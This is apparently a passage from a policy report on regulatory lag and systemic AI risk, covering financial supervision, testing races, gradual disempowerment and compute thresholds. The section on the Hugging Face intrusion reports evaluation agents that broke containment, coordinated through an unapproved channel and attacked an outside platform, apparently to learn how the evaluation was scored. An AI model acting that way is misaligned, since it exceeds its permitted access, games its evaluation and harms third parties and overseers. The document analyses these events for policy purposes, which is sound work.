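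Recent evidence from finance partly supports them, since firms have been cautious about giving AI agents authority. In an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of full-survey respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But 46% already had agents that could act within set limits, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Eighteen months earlier, the Bank of England had said agents were not widespread. Even if firms take decades to hand over authority completely, agents may have a worrying amount of it before a law that takes four years to apply comes into effect.

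The survey counts the firms that use agents but does not measure how hard it would be for them to stop. Entrenchment depends on that difficulty, so a government that wants to detect entrenchment should ask firms how long they could operate with the system switched off.

### Competition that penalises caution

A developer that tests its model longer than its rivals do may lose customers, even if every developer would prefer that they all test. A small example with invented numbers shows when this happens.

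Two developers compete for a market worth 100. Three more months of testing costs a developer 5 and prevents accidents that would damage trust in the whole industry. If both test, each earns 45. If neither tests, accidents cost each developer 20, and each earns 30. If only one tests, its rival releases first and wins 70 of the market. The untested model's accidents then cost each developer 10, which leaves the hasty developer with 60 and the careful one with 15. Each earns more by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and end up with 30. A rule requiring both to test would give each 45.

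The result depends heavily on the reward for being first. If the hasty developer won only 52% of the market, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the rule would be unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor think that markets and sector regulators often reward safety. They point to self-driving cars, where Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi efforts after serious accidents while the more careful Waymo expanded. But passengers can hear about a crash and the authorities can suspend a permit, whereas a company choosing between two AI models can't easily see which developer tested more thoroughly.

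Liability also discourages haste, but it is weakest for the large, spreading harms that make a failure systemic, because a developer can't pay out more than it owns. If an accident might cost society $50 billion, liability gives the owners of a company worth $1 billion reason to worry about only the first billion.

A timely rule might not have helped either, because careful developers still lose customers if the rule binds developers in only one country and their main rivals work in another. Competition is therefore a better argument for rules shared across countries than for early rules. In the example, delay does the same amount of harm in every round. It multiplies the harm only when untested models accumulate in systems that other people depend on.

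### Damage that accumulates without a crisis

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher of AI, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of rights. These harms weaken institutions and make one another worse, until society collapses from a shock it would once have survived. Regulators who handle each harm separately might judge every one tolerable and miss their combined effect.

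Kolt and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could drive such a process. AI output ends up in public text, developers train new models on that text, and errors can compound from one generation of models to the next.

The most serious objection to the idea of accumulative risk is that societies repair damage. Newspapers expose manipulation, companies patch their software and courts compensate victims. Suppose new harms add 2 units of damage each year, and society repairs 20% of the existing damage. The total never rises above 10 units, because at that level repair removes 2 units a year. If collapse begins at 15 units, these harms never cause it, however long they continue.

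Under the same arithmetic, Kasirzadeh's argument would work if repair slowed. If the repair rate falls from 20% to 10%, the damage climbs towards 20 and passes 15 in the seventh year, though it never rises by more than 1 unit a year. Public action is part of the repair, so slower institutions could in principle let harm grow from tolerable to intolerable. But neither rate has been measured for any real society, and much of the repair, like better passwords or a more sceptical public, needs no AI law.

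*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related danger. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. Something similar happens in states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer depend on workers can lobby for laws that suit them. People could therefore lose control, possibly permanently, even if no AI seeks power or deceives anyone.

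Critics can answer that people would still own the companies and hold the votes. If AI systems did what their users wanted, citizens could have AI advisers that read every bill and warned them when an institution stopped serving them. On this view, people would lose control only if the AI systems were misaligned or if voters ignored repeated warnings while they could still act. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition keeps reducing human involvement, because a firm or state that insists on it falls behind one that doesn't. The dispute is whether people can act together before they lose their bargaining power, and no existing data settle it.

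Lag would matter a great deal if gradual disempowerment is real, because the ability to pass laws is part of what people would lose. A car exhaust law still reduces pollution if it passes late, but by the time a law to protect human control passes, there might be no institution willing to enforce it. This argument, however, assumes that a workable safeguard exists. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring and strengthening human influence, but they don't have a tested rule that governments are slow to adopt, so for now the problem is not knowing what to do.

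### Cascades between connected systems

In a cascade, one failure causes the next, whereas institutions that share a model fail together from a single cause. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a power cut that disrupts the internet, which power companies need to run the grid, so more areas lose power. They expect similar cascades as companies connect AI agents to financial markets and essential services.

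A simple model shows why a few extra connections between systems can greatly increase the damage from one failure. Suppose each failed system brings down R others on average in a very large network. If R is below 1, the expected number of failures, including the first, is 1/(1 − R). That is two systems at R = 0.5, five at 0.8 and ten at 0.9. Raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the expected number of failures, even though the first failure is no more likely. If R is 1 or above, the cascade may not stop until most of the network has failed.

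This is the clearest way lag could multiply a risk. If companies keep adding connections while nobody requires them to build in breaks, R rises during the delay, and the expected damage rises faster than R.

Legislators can't predict the path of a cascade, which is a good argument against detailed rules because they could protect the wrong link. Safeguards such as manual fallbacks, limits on what an agent may do alone, and the circuit breakers that pause trading on stock markets don't depend on a forecast. Sector law already requires electricity, water and telecoms companies to have safeguards of this kind, whether or not AI caused the fault. However, older law may miss a new connection between two sectors, even if each meets its own rules.

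Kolt and colleagues also say the AI Act's definition of systemic risk largely ignores cascades. They omit the definition's requirement that a risk can spread at scale along the value chain, from a model to the products built on it. Their criticism is still partly right, because that requirement doesn't cover a failure that spreads between sectors, such as from a water plant to a data centre.

### What financial supervisors have found

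Finance is a good place to check these mechanisms because its supervisors routinely look for systemic risk. Their warnings became much sharper between 2025 and 2026. The Bank of England's 2025 paper mostly discussed what might happen if firms used more AI. By the end of August 2026, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and chair of the Financial Stability Board, was telling the G20 that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the global financial system. According to Seers's report for Reuters, he also warned that many countries have no systems to manage the deployment of advanced models.

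Bailey's warning is mainly about attackers who use AI, and the damage they could do depends on shared suppliers. In July, the Bank of England set out three scenarios. In the most favourable, defenders find and fix software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and the main problem is constant patching, which can itself cause outages. In the middle scenario, the big banks defend themselves well, but an attack on a common supplier, or on the energy or telecoms companies they all need, disrupts many of them at once. In the worst, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows until a system-wide event becomes much more likely.

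The favourable scenario requires that AI doesn't quickly get better at carrying out attacks, that malicious actors don't quickly obtain it, and that defenders adapt fast enough. Four months later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) made the first two conditions look doubtful. It found that frontier AI had continued to improve, notably in agents and in models that anyone can download. It also found that common technologies and providers were deepening connections across the financial system.

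Supervisors have less evidence about AI agents that trade or move money. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's financial policy committee still considers agents to have a limited role in systemically important functions. But the committee worries that many agents reacting to the same news could shift deposits and investments faster than banks or regulators can respond, even if each agent does exactly what its owner intended. Checking the agents one by one would not reveal this risk. To study it, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers into a simulated market.

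A simulation is useful partly because there is so little real data. For its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board surveyed its member authorities and received 28 responses. Most respondents collected data on firms' use of AI, but few collected data on whether AI makes firms trade alike. In Liu's terms, this is observational lag, and the missing data concern the one quantity that the shared-model calculation shows to be decisive.

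Supervisors acknowledge that their rules are also behind. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in Portugal that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Milliken, writing for Reuters, describes her remarks as the Bank's first signal that AI needs its own rules. The Financial Stability Board has so far responded with a list of 12 sound practices, which Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, dates to October. When the Board consulted on the draft, it said the practices would not set an international standard and did not target the risks of frontier models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

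The same supervisors also warn about a separate risk, an AI investment bust. AI companies now make up around half the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022, and they are borrowing heavily to build data centres. The Bank of England examined a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI profits, American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters and British GDP drops by 2.2 percentage points. In this scenario, most of the harm to Britain comes through more expensive credit and falling share prices. Earlier stress tests showed that British banks could withstand a shock of that size, although the Bank warns that borrowed money in the markets could amplify a fall.

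A bust could happen even if every AI model were safe, and faster AI legislation wouldn't prevent it. The relevant tools are older ones, such as bank capital requirements and limits on borrowing, so a bust wouldn't be evidence of lag in AI regulation. The two risks would combine, however, if a bust bankrupted an AI company that many banks relied on, because the banks would lose a shared supplier in the middle of a financial crisis.

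### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

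Several laws already in force did not prevent the incident. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime, but hacking laws generally require proof that a person intended to do it. California's frontier AI act had applied since January. It requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover risks from using models internally, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But the act sets no standard for containing a model during a test, and its reporting requirement applies only after an incident has occurred.

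The EU's duties for the most capable models already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. If it had been able to, OpenAI might have been more careful. But the AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would have had limited force if the agents ran on an unreleased model. If New York's act had been in force, it would have led to a faster report of the intrusion but would not have prevented it.

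The White House accord comes closest to addressing the problem, because it promises controls meant to keep models out of systems they shouldn't reach. Minimum standards for those controls might have changed the outcome if they had been in place in June 2026. But a rule that only required developers to isolate their test agents would have achieved little, because OpenAI believed it had done that. To make a difference, the rule would have had to require an attempt to break the isolation before the evaluation began, and a mechanism to halt the agents when they contacted an outside system.

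Such tests need the same verified containment whoever runs them, so moving them out of the companies wouldn't be enough. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’ to global financial system*, notes that models also took unauthorised action against third-party systems in evaluations at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). If the state proves this, it will support both sides of the argument about lag. A timely containment rule could have addressed a foreseeable accident, but the company could also have prevented it without a new law, and a court can hold the company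 responsible. However, the suit came four months after the attack, and holding a company liable for one intrusion is a poor substitute for containing a later one that spreads.

### A test for blaming lag

Before blaming regulatory lag for a systemic AI failure, an investigator should be able to show that the harm spread, that delay let dependence on AI grow, and that a workable safeguard was available in time, meaning that engineers knew how to build it and an authority could have required it. The investigator also has to check that no older law or private incentive had already put the safeguard in place.

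Regulatory delay makes an AI failure larger when more institutions come to depend on the same system in the meantime. Suppose ten banks used an AI supplier when regulators could first have required a tested fallback, and 60 used it when it failed without one. The failure would hit six times as many banks as it would have on the earlier date. If 60 banks had used the supplier on both dates, the delay would still have left them without a fallback, but it would not have increased the number of banks affected.

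The intrusion into Hugging Face meets only part of this test. Containment was a known precaution, although OpenAI's version failed. But the intrusion hit a single platform and would have become systemic only if damage had spread to the many developers who download models there. An AI investment bust could spread, but a late AI safety rule would not be the cause. Gradual disempowerment fails the test for now because there is no known safeguard that governments could have adopted.

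Finance's reliance on shared suppliers is the closest example of regulatory lag making AI failures systemic, although no such failure has yet spread through the system. The Bank of England reports that common providers are making the financial system more interconnected, and British regulators have a legal power designed for this problem. If a shared AI supplier brings down many banks before regulators have used that power, regulatory lag will have helped make the failure systemic.

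## Whether to regulate early or wait for evidence

Regulatory lag can be useful because a government that waits may learn that a feared harm is real and write a better rule, or learn that it isn't and avoid an unnecessary one. The evidence dilemma arises because damage may also accumulate during the wait. A small calculation shows how to weigh the benefit of better evidence against that damage.

### A two-period example

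Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule on some AI product would cost society 10. Without the rule, there is a 20% chance that the product does harm worth 100 and an 80% chance that it does none. After one period, everyone knows whether the product is harmful. Regulating now costs 10 either way. If the government waits, it imposes the rule only if the harm turns out to be real, but by then a share k of that harm has become irreversible. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × (10 + 100k) = 2 + 20k.

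Waiting costs less than regulating early when k, the share of the harm that becomes irreversible, is below 0.4. Waiting costs 4 when k is 0.1 and 16 when k is 0.7. In general, waiting costs less when k is below C(1 − p)/(pH), where p is the chance of harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the rule. The table keeps H at 100 and varies p and C.

| Chance of harm | Cost of the rule | Waiting is cheaper if the irreversible share is below |
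|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | No limit: waiting is always cheaper |
| 10% | 10 | 90% |
| 20% | 10 | 40% |
| 50% | 10 | 10% |
| 20% | 20 | 80% |
| 20% | 5 | 20% |
| 20% | 2 | 8% |

At a 5% chance, the expected harm is 5, so a rule costing 10 isn't worth passing until evidence arrives, but a rule costing 2 is better than waiting unless nearly all the harm can be undone. It is therefore consistent for an official to demand a cheap filter on sexual deepfakes today but want more evidence before ordering an expensive redesign of hiring software.

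The example assumes that the rule works perfectly, that it costs the same next period, and that its cost can't be recovered if it proves unnecessary. It also assumes that waiting always reveals the truth, which is doubtful for AI because the tests are becoming less reliable. If a period of waiting had a 50% chance of exposing a real harm, waiting would never cost less than 10, whatever the value of k. If no evidence appeared, a government that did nothing would miss half of the real harms, and one that passed the rule anyway would have gained nothing by waiting.

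If a law takes four years to pass whenever drafting begins, k should count only the extra harm that one more year of waiting allows. That extra harm is modest if harm grows steadily, but it can be large if harm accelerates. Suppose the irreversible share doubles every year, from 5% after one year to 40% after four and 80% after five. Waiting a year would add at most 5 percentage points to the irreversible share for a government that could legislate overnight, but 40 points, the break-even figure, for one that needs four years. Slow governments therefore have a particular reason to start early on accelerating risks.

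### Whether evidence comes from time or from use

Economists have built fuller models, mostly of how fast society should adopt a risky technology. Firms rarely delay adoption for the public's benefit, so slow adoption usually requires early regulation. A model that favours slow adoption therefore supports regulating early.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capability. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

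A sector should switch when its yearly gain exceeds its expected loss. If the new technology suits the sector as well as the old one, the condition is:

QN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − 1)QN/(ρ − gN)]

QO and QN are the sector's output with the old and new technology, gO and gN are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The probability that a disaster is coming is μ, the disaster's yearly arrival rate is λ, and the chance that the sector can't switch back is η. Damage is δ times the new technology's output.

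In the illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year, η is one half, ρ is 4% and gO is 2%. Even for the safest sector, where δ is 1, the right-hand side equals a quarter of the old technology's output, so the new technology would have to be 25% more productive to justify switching at the start. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and the required productivity gain falls too. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth.

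If the technology adds 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage once society is stuck with it, and because a short delay sacrifices less of its value when more of the benefit lies in the future. This holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the potential damage is small, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

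Private firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The figures of 40 and 60 years are too uncertain to serve as a timetable, because they depend on an assumed 20% chance of disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman reached that number by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters, and they acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about such values.

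Their recommendation depends most on their assumption about how society learns. In their model, beliefs improve at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so holding back doesn't slow learning. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) reverses this assumption. Its model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of possible uses that society adopts in the first period.

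Suppose full use of an AI system brings a benefit of 1 per period, and damage of 4 per period if the system is harmful. Suppose also that one period of full use reveals whether it is harmful. At a 30% chance of harm, the expected value of the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, so using the system for that period alone is not worthwhile. But there is a 70% chance that the system is safe and yields 1 in the second period. If society values next period's benefits at nine tenths of this period's, that chance is worth 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, today. The total is 0.43, so using the system is worthwhile, provided that society can stop if it proves harmful.

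If society can't stop using the system, the same figures favour not using it at all. At a 26% chance of harm, which is still slightly too risky on present beliefs, the best choice is to adopt about half of the possible uses and observe the results. At 20%, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt every use, but one who expects evidence should begin with just over two thirds. The table gives Gans's general results for first-period use, compared with the case where nobody learns anything. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI on present beliefs, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

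| Can society reverse adoption? | If use reveals harm | If laboratory study reveals harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | More use | No change |
| No, and the planner is an optimist | Less use | Less use |
| No, and the planner is a pessimist | More use, unless the risk is too high | No change |

Both papers therefore advise caution when adoption is irreversible and AI looks beneficial on balance. They disagree mainly about where evidence comes from, which depends on the harm. Laboratories can test whether a model gives a novice useful instructions for making a pathogen, and it would be terrible to learn that from experience instead. But they can't show how a generation of students will adapt to software that writes their essays. Gans argues that studying a product before release reveals its direct effects but misses how people's behavior changes once everyone has it.

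However, his assumption about learning favors fast adoption. In his model, adopting 1% of possible uses gives only a 1% chance of finding a real harm. A well-run trial in 1% of a country's schools could detect a fall in exam results nearly as well as national adoption would, while leaving the other 99% untouched. For common, measurable harms, a limited trial provides most of the knowledge at little risk. It works less well for rare accidents or for effects that appear only when everybody uses AI.

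In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that evidence about a technology's danger comes both with time and with use, and that the regulator knows less than the company and can't be sure what the company wants. The policy with the best guaranteed outcome is a cap on how far the technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A company that chooses to stay below the cap keeps open the option to stop, which also benefits society, so the regulator needn't penalise or reward it for its speed. The result favours regulating from the start with an adjustable limit. But the right cap depends on the regulator's beliefs about the danger, and the regulator must be able to measure the technology's scale.

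### How training-compute thresholds lost accuracy

Scale is hard to measure. The best-known example is Article 51 of the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

Training compute was a sensible choice of regulatory threshold at the time. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, that more compute has generally meant a more capable model. Developers can estimate the amount before training begins, and outsiders can check it. Because large training runs are expensive, the duties fall on well-funded companies.

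The link between training compute and capability weakened when developers found that models could also improve with more compute at the time of use, known as inference compute. For example, a model can reason for longer about a question, or try many answers and keep the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth a roughly fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations is at a tenth of the EU threshold. By this rule, with 10,000 times as much inference compute, it would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 operations, some 60 times the threshold.

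The rule of thumb has limits, because extra inference helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop helping after a point. Users also pay for the extra compute with each use. Even so, Ord thought OpenAI's "deep research" tool might already outperform a system trained with 10^26 operations while staying below that threshold.

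Legislators can't simply add inference to the compute count, because the same model would then be above the threshold for some customers and below it for others. The law would have to regulate uses as well as models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU, American and British approaches and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Ansari still considers training compute a useful first screen, as long as authorities don't rely on it alone.

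The threshold also covers too many models. It was meant to identify the most advanced, but in April Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Raising it would exclude the ordinary models but miss more of those that rely on inference. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with regular reviews. They still think compute is the best measure available before a model's release.

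This misfire has done limited damage because the threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also classify models on other grounds. A law that relied on compute alone would have done much worse.

### Compliance costs and incumbents

Early rules can also protect the companies they are meant to control. The Commission estimates that compliance costs an extra €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). A cost of €40,000 is 10% of revenue for a product that earns €400,000, but 0.04% for one that earns €100 million. Some small suppliers would leave the market or never enter it.

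This matters for systemic risk as well as for competition. If a rule makes each hiring or credit-scoring program safer but leaves only three suppliers, more institutions will fail together when one program breaks.

The size of the effect is unknown because the EU's high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* should reduce the effect by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized companies. The argument is also weaker for frontier models, because training one already costs far more than a start-up can afford.

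Waiting doesn't avoid every drawback of regulation either. Gans cites research in which patents on implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability might be extended. Companies seem to have reacted to what the law might become. A government that says it is waiting for evidence leaves AI companies with much the same uncertainty, possibly for years.

### Rules written to be revised

The case for waiting is weaker when a government can easily change the rule. In the two-period example, suppose the government can repeal an unnecessary rule after one period and save half its cost. Acting now would then cost 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6, and waiting is cheaper only if k is below 0.2. Repeal saves less if companies have already paid to redesign their products.

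Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to use its delegated powers to amend the compute threshold when technological change makes this necessary. By July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review was among the Commission's priorities in February 2026. In April, four months before it could start fining developers, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

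A power to revise therefore shortens the legal procedure but doesn't guarantee a decision. Kolt and colleagues point out that the main AI governance frameworks have ways to adapt but don't specify what information should lead to a change. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues don't consider this vagueness a defect in itself, because rules that try to anticipate everything also fail. But the vagueness leaves the timing of revisions to politics, unless governments agree in advance what evidence would require one.

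### Positions in 2026

Advocates of precaution now include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called in September for the AI industry to slow down, with outside evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) observes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of this had been EU law since August 2025, which Amodei didn't mention. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed options that include a temporary pause and a cap on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1% a month. People who fear a permanent loss of human control believe, in effect, that k is close to 1. On that view, waiting is a mistake even if that loss is fairly unlikely.

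People who put innovation first usually dispute how likely the harm is or stress the burden of the rule. Raposo's complaint about overregulation and the White House's preference for voluntary commitments are examples. France and Germany's position on the compute threshold is narrower, since raising the threshold would still leave the most advanced models under the Act. The case for innovation first is strongest for harms that are easy to reverse. It doesn't resolve the worry about a catastrophe unless the catastrophe is very unlikely or the proposed rule wouldn't prevent it.

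A third group would use the wait to build government capacity. Kolt and colleagues want policymakers to have the resources to intervene early and at scale. Gans recommends investing in cybersecurity, education and social security to limit the damage if harms appear, and he also suggests institutional changes that let governments react faster. This approach can appeal to both other camps because a capable regulator can more quickly stop dangers and let safe products through.

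Time is useful only if someone uses it. Li Gan (2026) shows this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* with a model of a frontier developer. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying development by more than 12 months, because a rival might then catch up. In the main scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap without further safety research, so that research would have to halve the risk 5.8 times. This would take about 17 months with all computing power devoted to it. Development can last at most 30 months, so the regulator can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

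In the model, one version of the plan has a 75% chance of catastrophe, which falls to 8% if the developer does the safety research first. Customers then lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The model supports measuring this effect early more strongly than it supports any particular length of delay.

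The two-period example can also be used to estimate the value of government capacity. With k at 0.2, waiting costs 6 if the truth always emerges. If a real harm has only a 50% chance of being discovered, waiting costs at least 13, so the government should act now at a cost of 10. Making the evidence reliable would therefore be worth up to 4, or two fifths of the cost of the rule.

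## Choosing the risks to track and linking immediate to long-term ones

A government that wants to track AI's risks needs a risk register, a maintained list of risks with the evidence, indicators, owner and planned response for each. People who study AI disagree about what belongs on it. Some argue that attention to a distant catastrophe takes money and staff from people whom AI is harming now. Others reply that present harms are real but small compared with those that more capable systems might cause.

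### The case for each side

The argument for putting present harms first is that they are more certain. When a woman's face appears in a fake sexual image, the victim and the harm are known, and the authorities know roughly what would help her. The editors of *Nature* urged readers in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They added that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine suits technology companies, because it attracts investment and weakens arguments for regulation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee took a milder view. It thought fears about human existence were exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it couldn't rule out a catastrophe. The same article raises the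 question of whose livelihoods are at stake, and argues that people in poorer countries already suffer from harms that wealthy countries' talk of extinction leaves out.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues the opposite case, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price thinks an AI that might threaten humanity should be at least that safe. A one in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths,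 far more than anyone attributes to AI today.

One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone halt anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities under discussion for AI are far from tiny, and that leading researchers in the field are among those giving the warning. That is a fair reply, although nobody has a track record of predicting this kind of event. A larger gap is that the argument sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously but doesn't settle how much to spend on it. That also depends on how much harm the spending would prevent, and money does little good against a danger that nobody yet knows how to reduce. Price wants governments to deal with both kinds of risk and calls the recent polarisation unnecessary.

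### The evidence on distraction

Whether concern about extinction crowds out attention to present harms is a factual question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype then draws effort away from present harms. Either step could be wrong. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and regulators won't necessarily neglect discrimination because the industry is well funded.

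The best experimental evidence is in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

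People who read about extinction became more inclined to think AI could cause it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They remained worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and every group rated those harms as more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. These results suggest that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms.

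The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, treating the study as showing that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Hoes was more modest when the University of Zurich announced the results, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, notes that the experiments leave the question open for funding, expertise, agenda-setting and regulatory attention.

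Unlike opinions, budgets have a fixed total. A survey participant can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but an office with 20 analysts can't assign 15 to each. If all 20 work on present harms and five move to future dangers, work on present harms falls by a quarter, even if the public is as worried about them as before. But concern about catastrophe might also persuade a finance ministry to pay for ten new posts, some of which would go to recording present incidents. A survey experiment can't distinguish these outcomes, but a government can if it records how many staff work on each risk and where the money for them came from.

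Evidence about governments is thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite imbalance. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches and public statements by African governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies from 13 countries and the Union. Economic development was the dominant theme. Discussion of safety was overwhelmingly about near-term matters such as disinformation, privacy and biased algorithms, and largely left out concentrated power and the dangers of more capable systems. The study measures what governments say, so it can't show what they fund either.

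The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect more than two years before its duties for hiring software are due. Missing standards would have delayed the rules on hiring software even if lawmakers had never discussed extinction risk. But a critic could easily misread the gap as evidence that concern about frontier models distracted lawmakers from protecting job applicants.

Campaigners worried about catastrophe may also have a practical reason to discuss immediate risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

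### How present harms connect to later ones

Immediate and long-term risks compete less if work on one also reduces the other, which can happen when they share a cause. For example, a company that cuts testing short to beat a rival might release a chatbot this year that flatters a suicidal teenager, and in three years an agent that it can't contain. A rule on testing before release would help with both. But the chatbot's failures aren't a reliable warning about the agent, because the company could fix the chatbot and keep cutting testing short.

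In other cases the present harm is an early form of the later one. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, expect the effects of AI on surveillance, jobs and military power to grow more disruptive as the systems improve. If they are right, measuring the harm today gives a government the first data points of a trend. They also note that researchers disagree about how far to extrapolate. Some regard the failures of current systems as small-scale versions of the trouble people would have controlling a far more capable AI, while others think the comparison is unwarranted. A register can make this dispute testable by predicting what should happen as models improve. If a harm grows with capability, newer models should already cause more of it per user than older ones, unless better safeguards have offset the increase.

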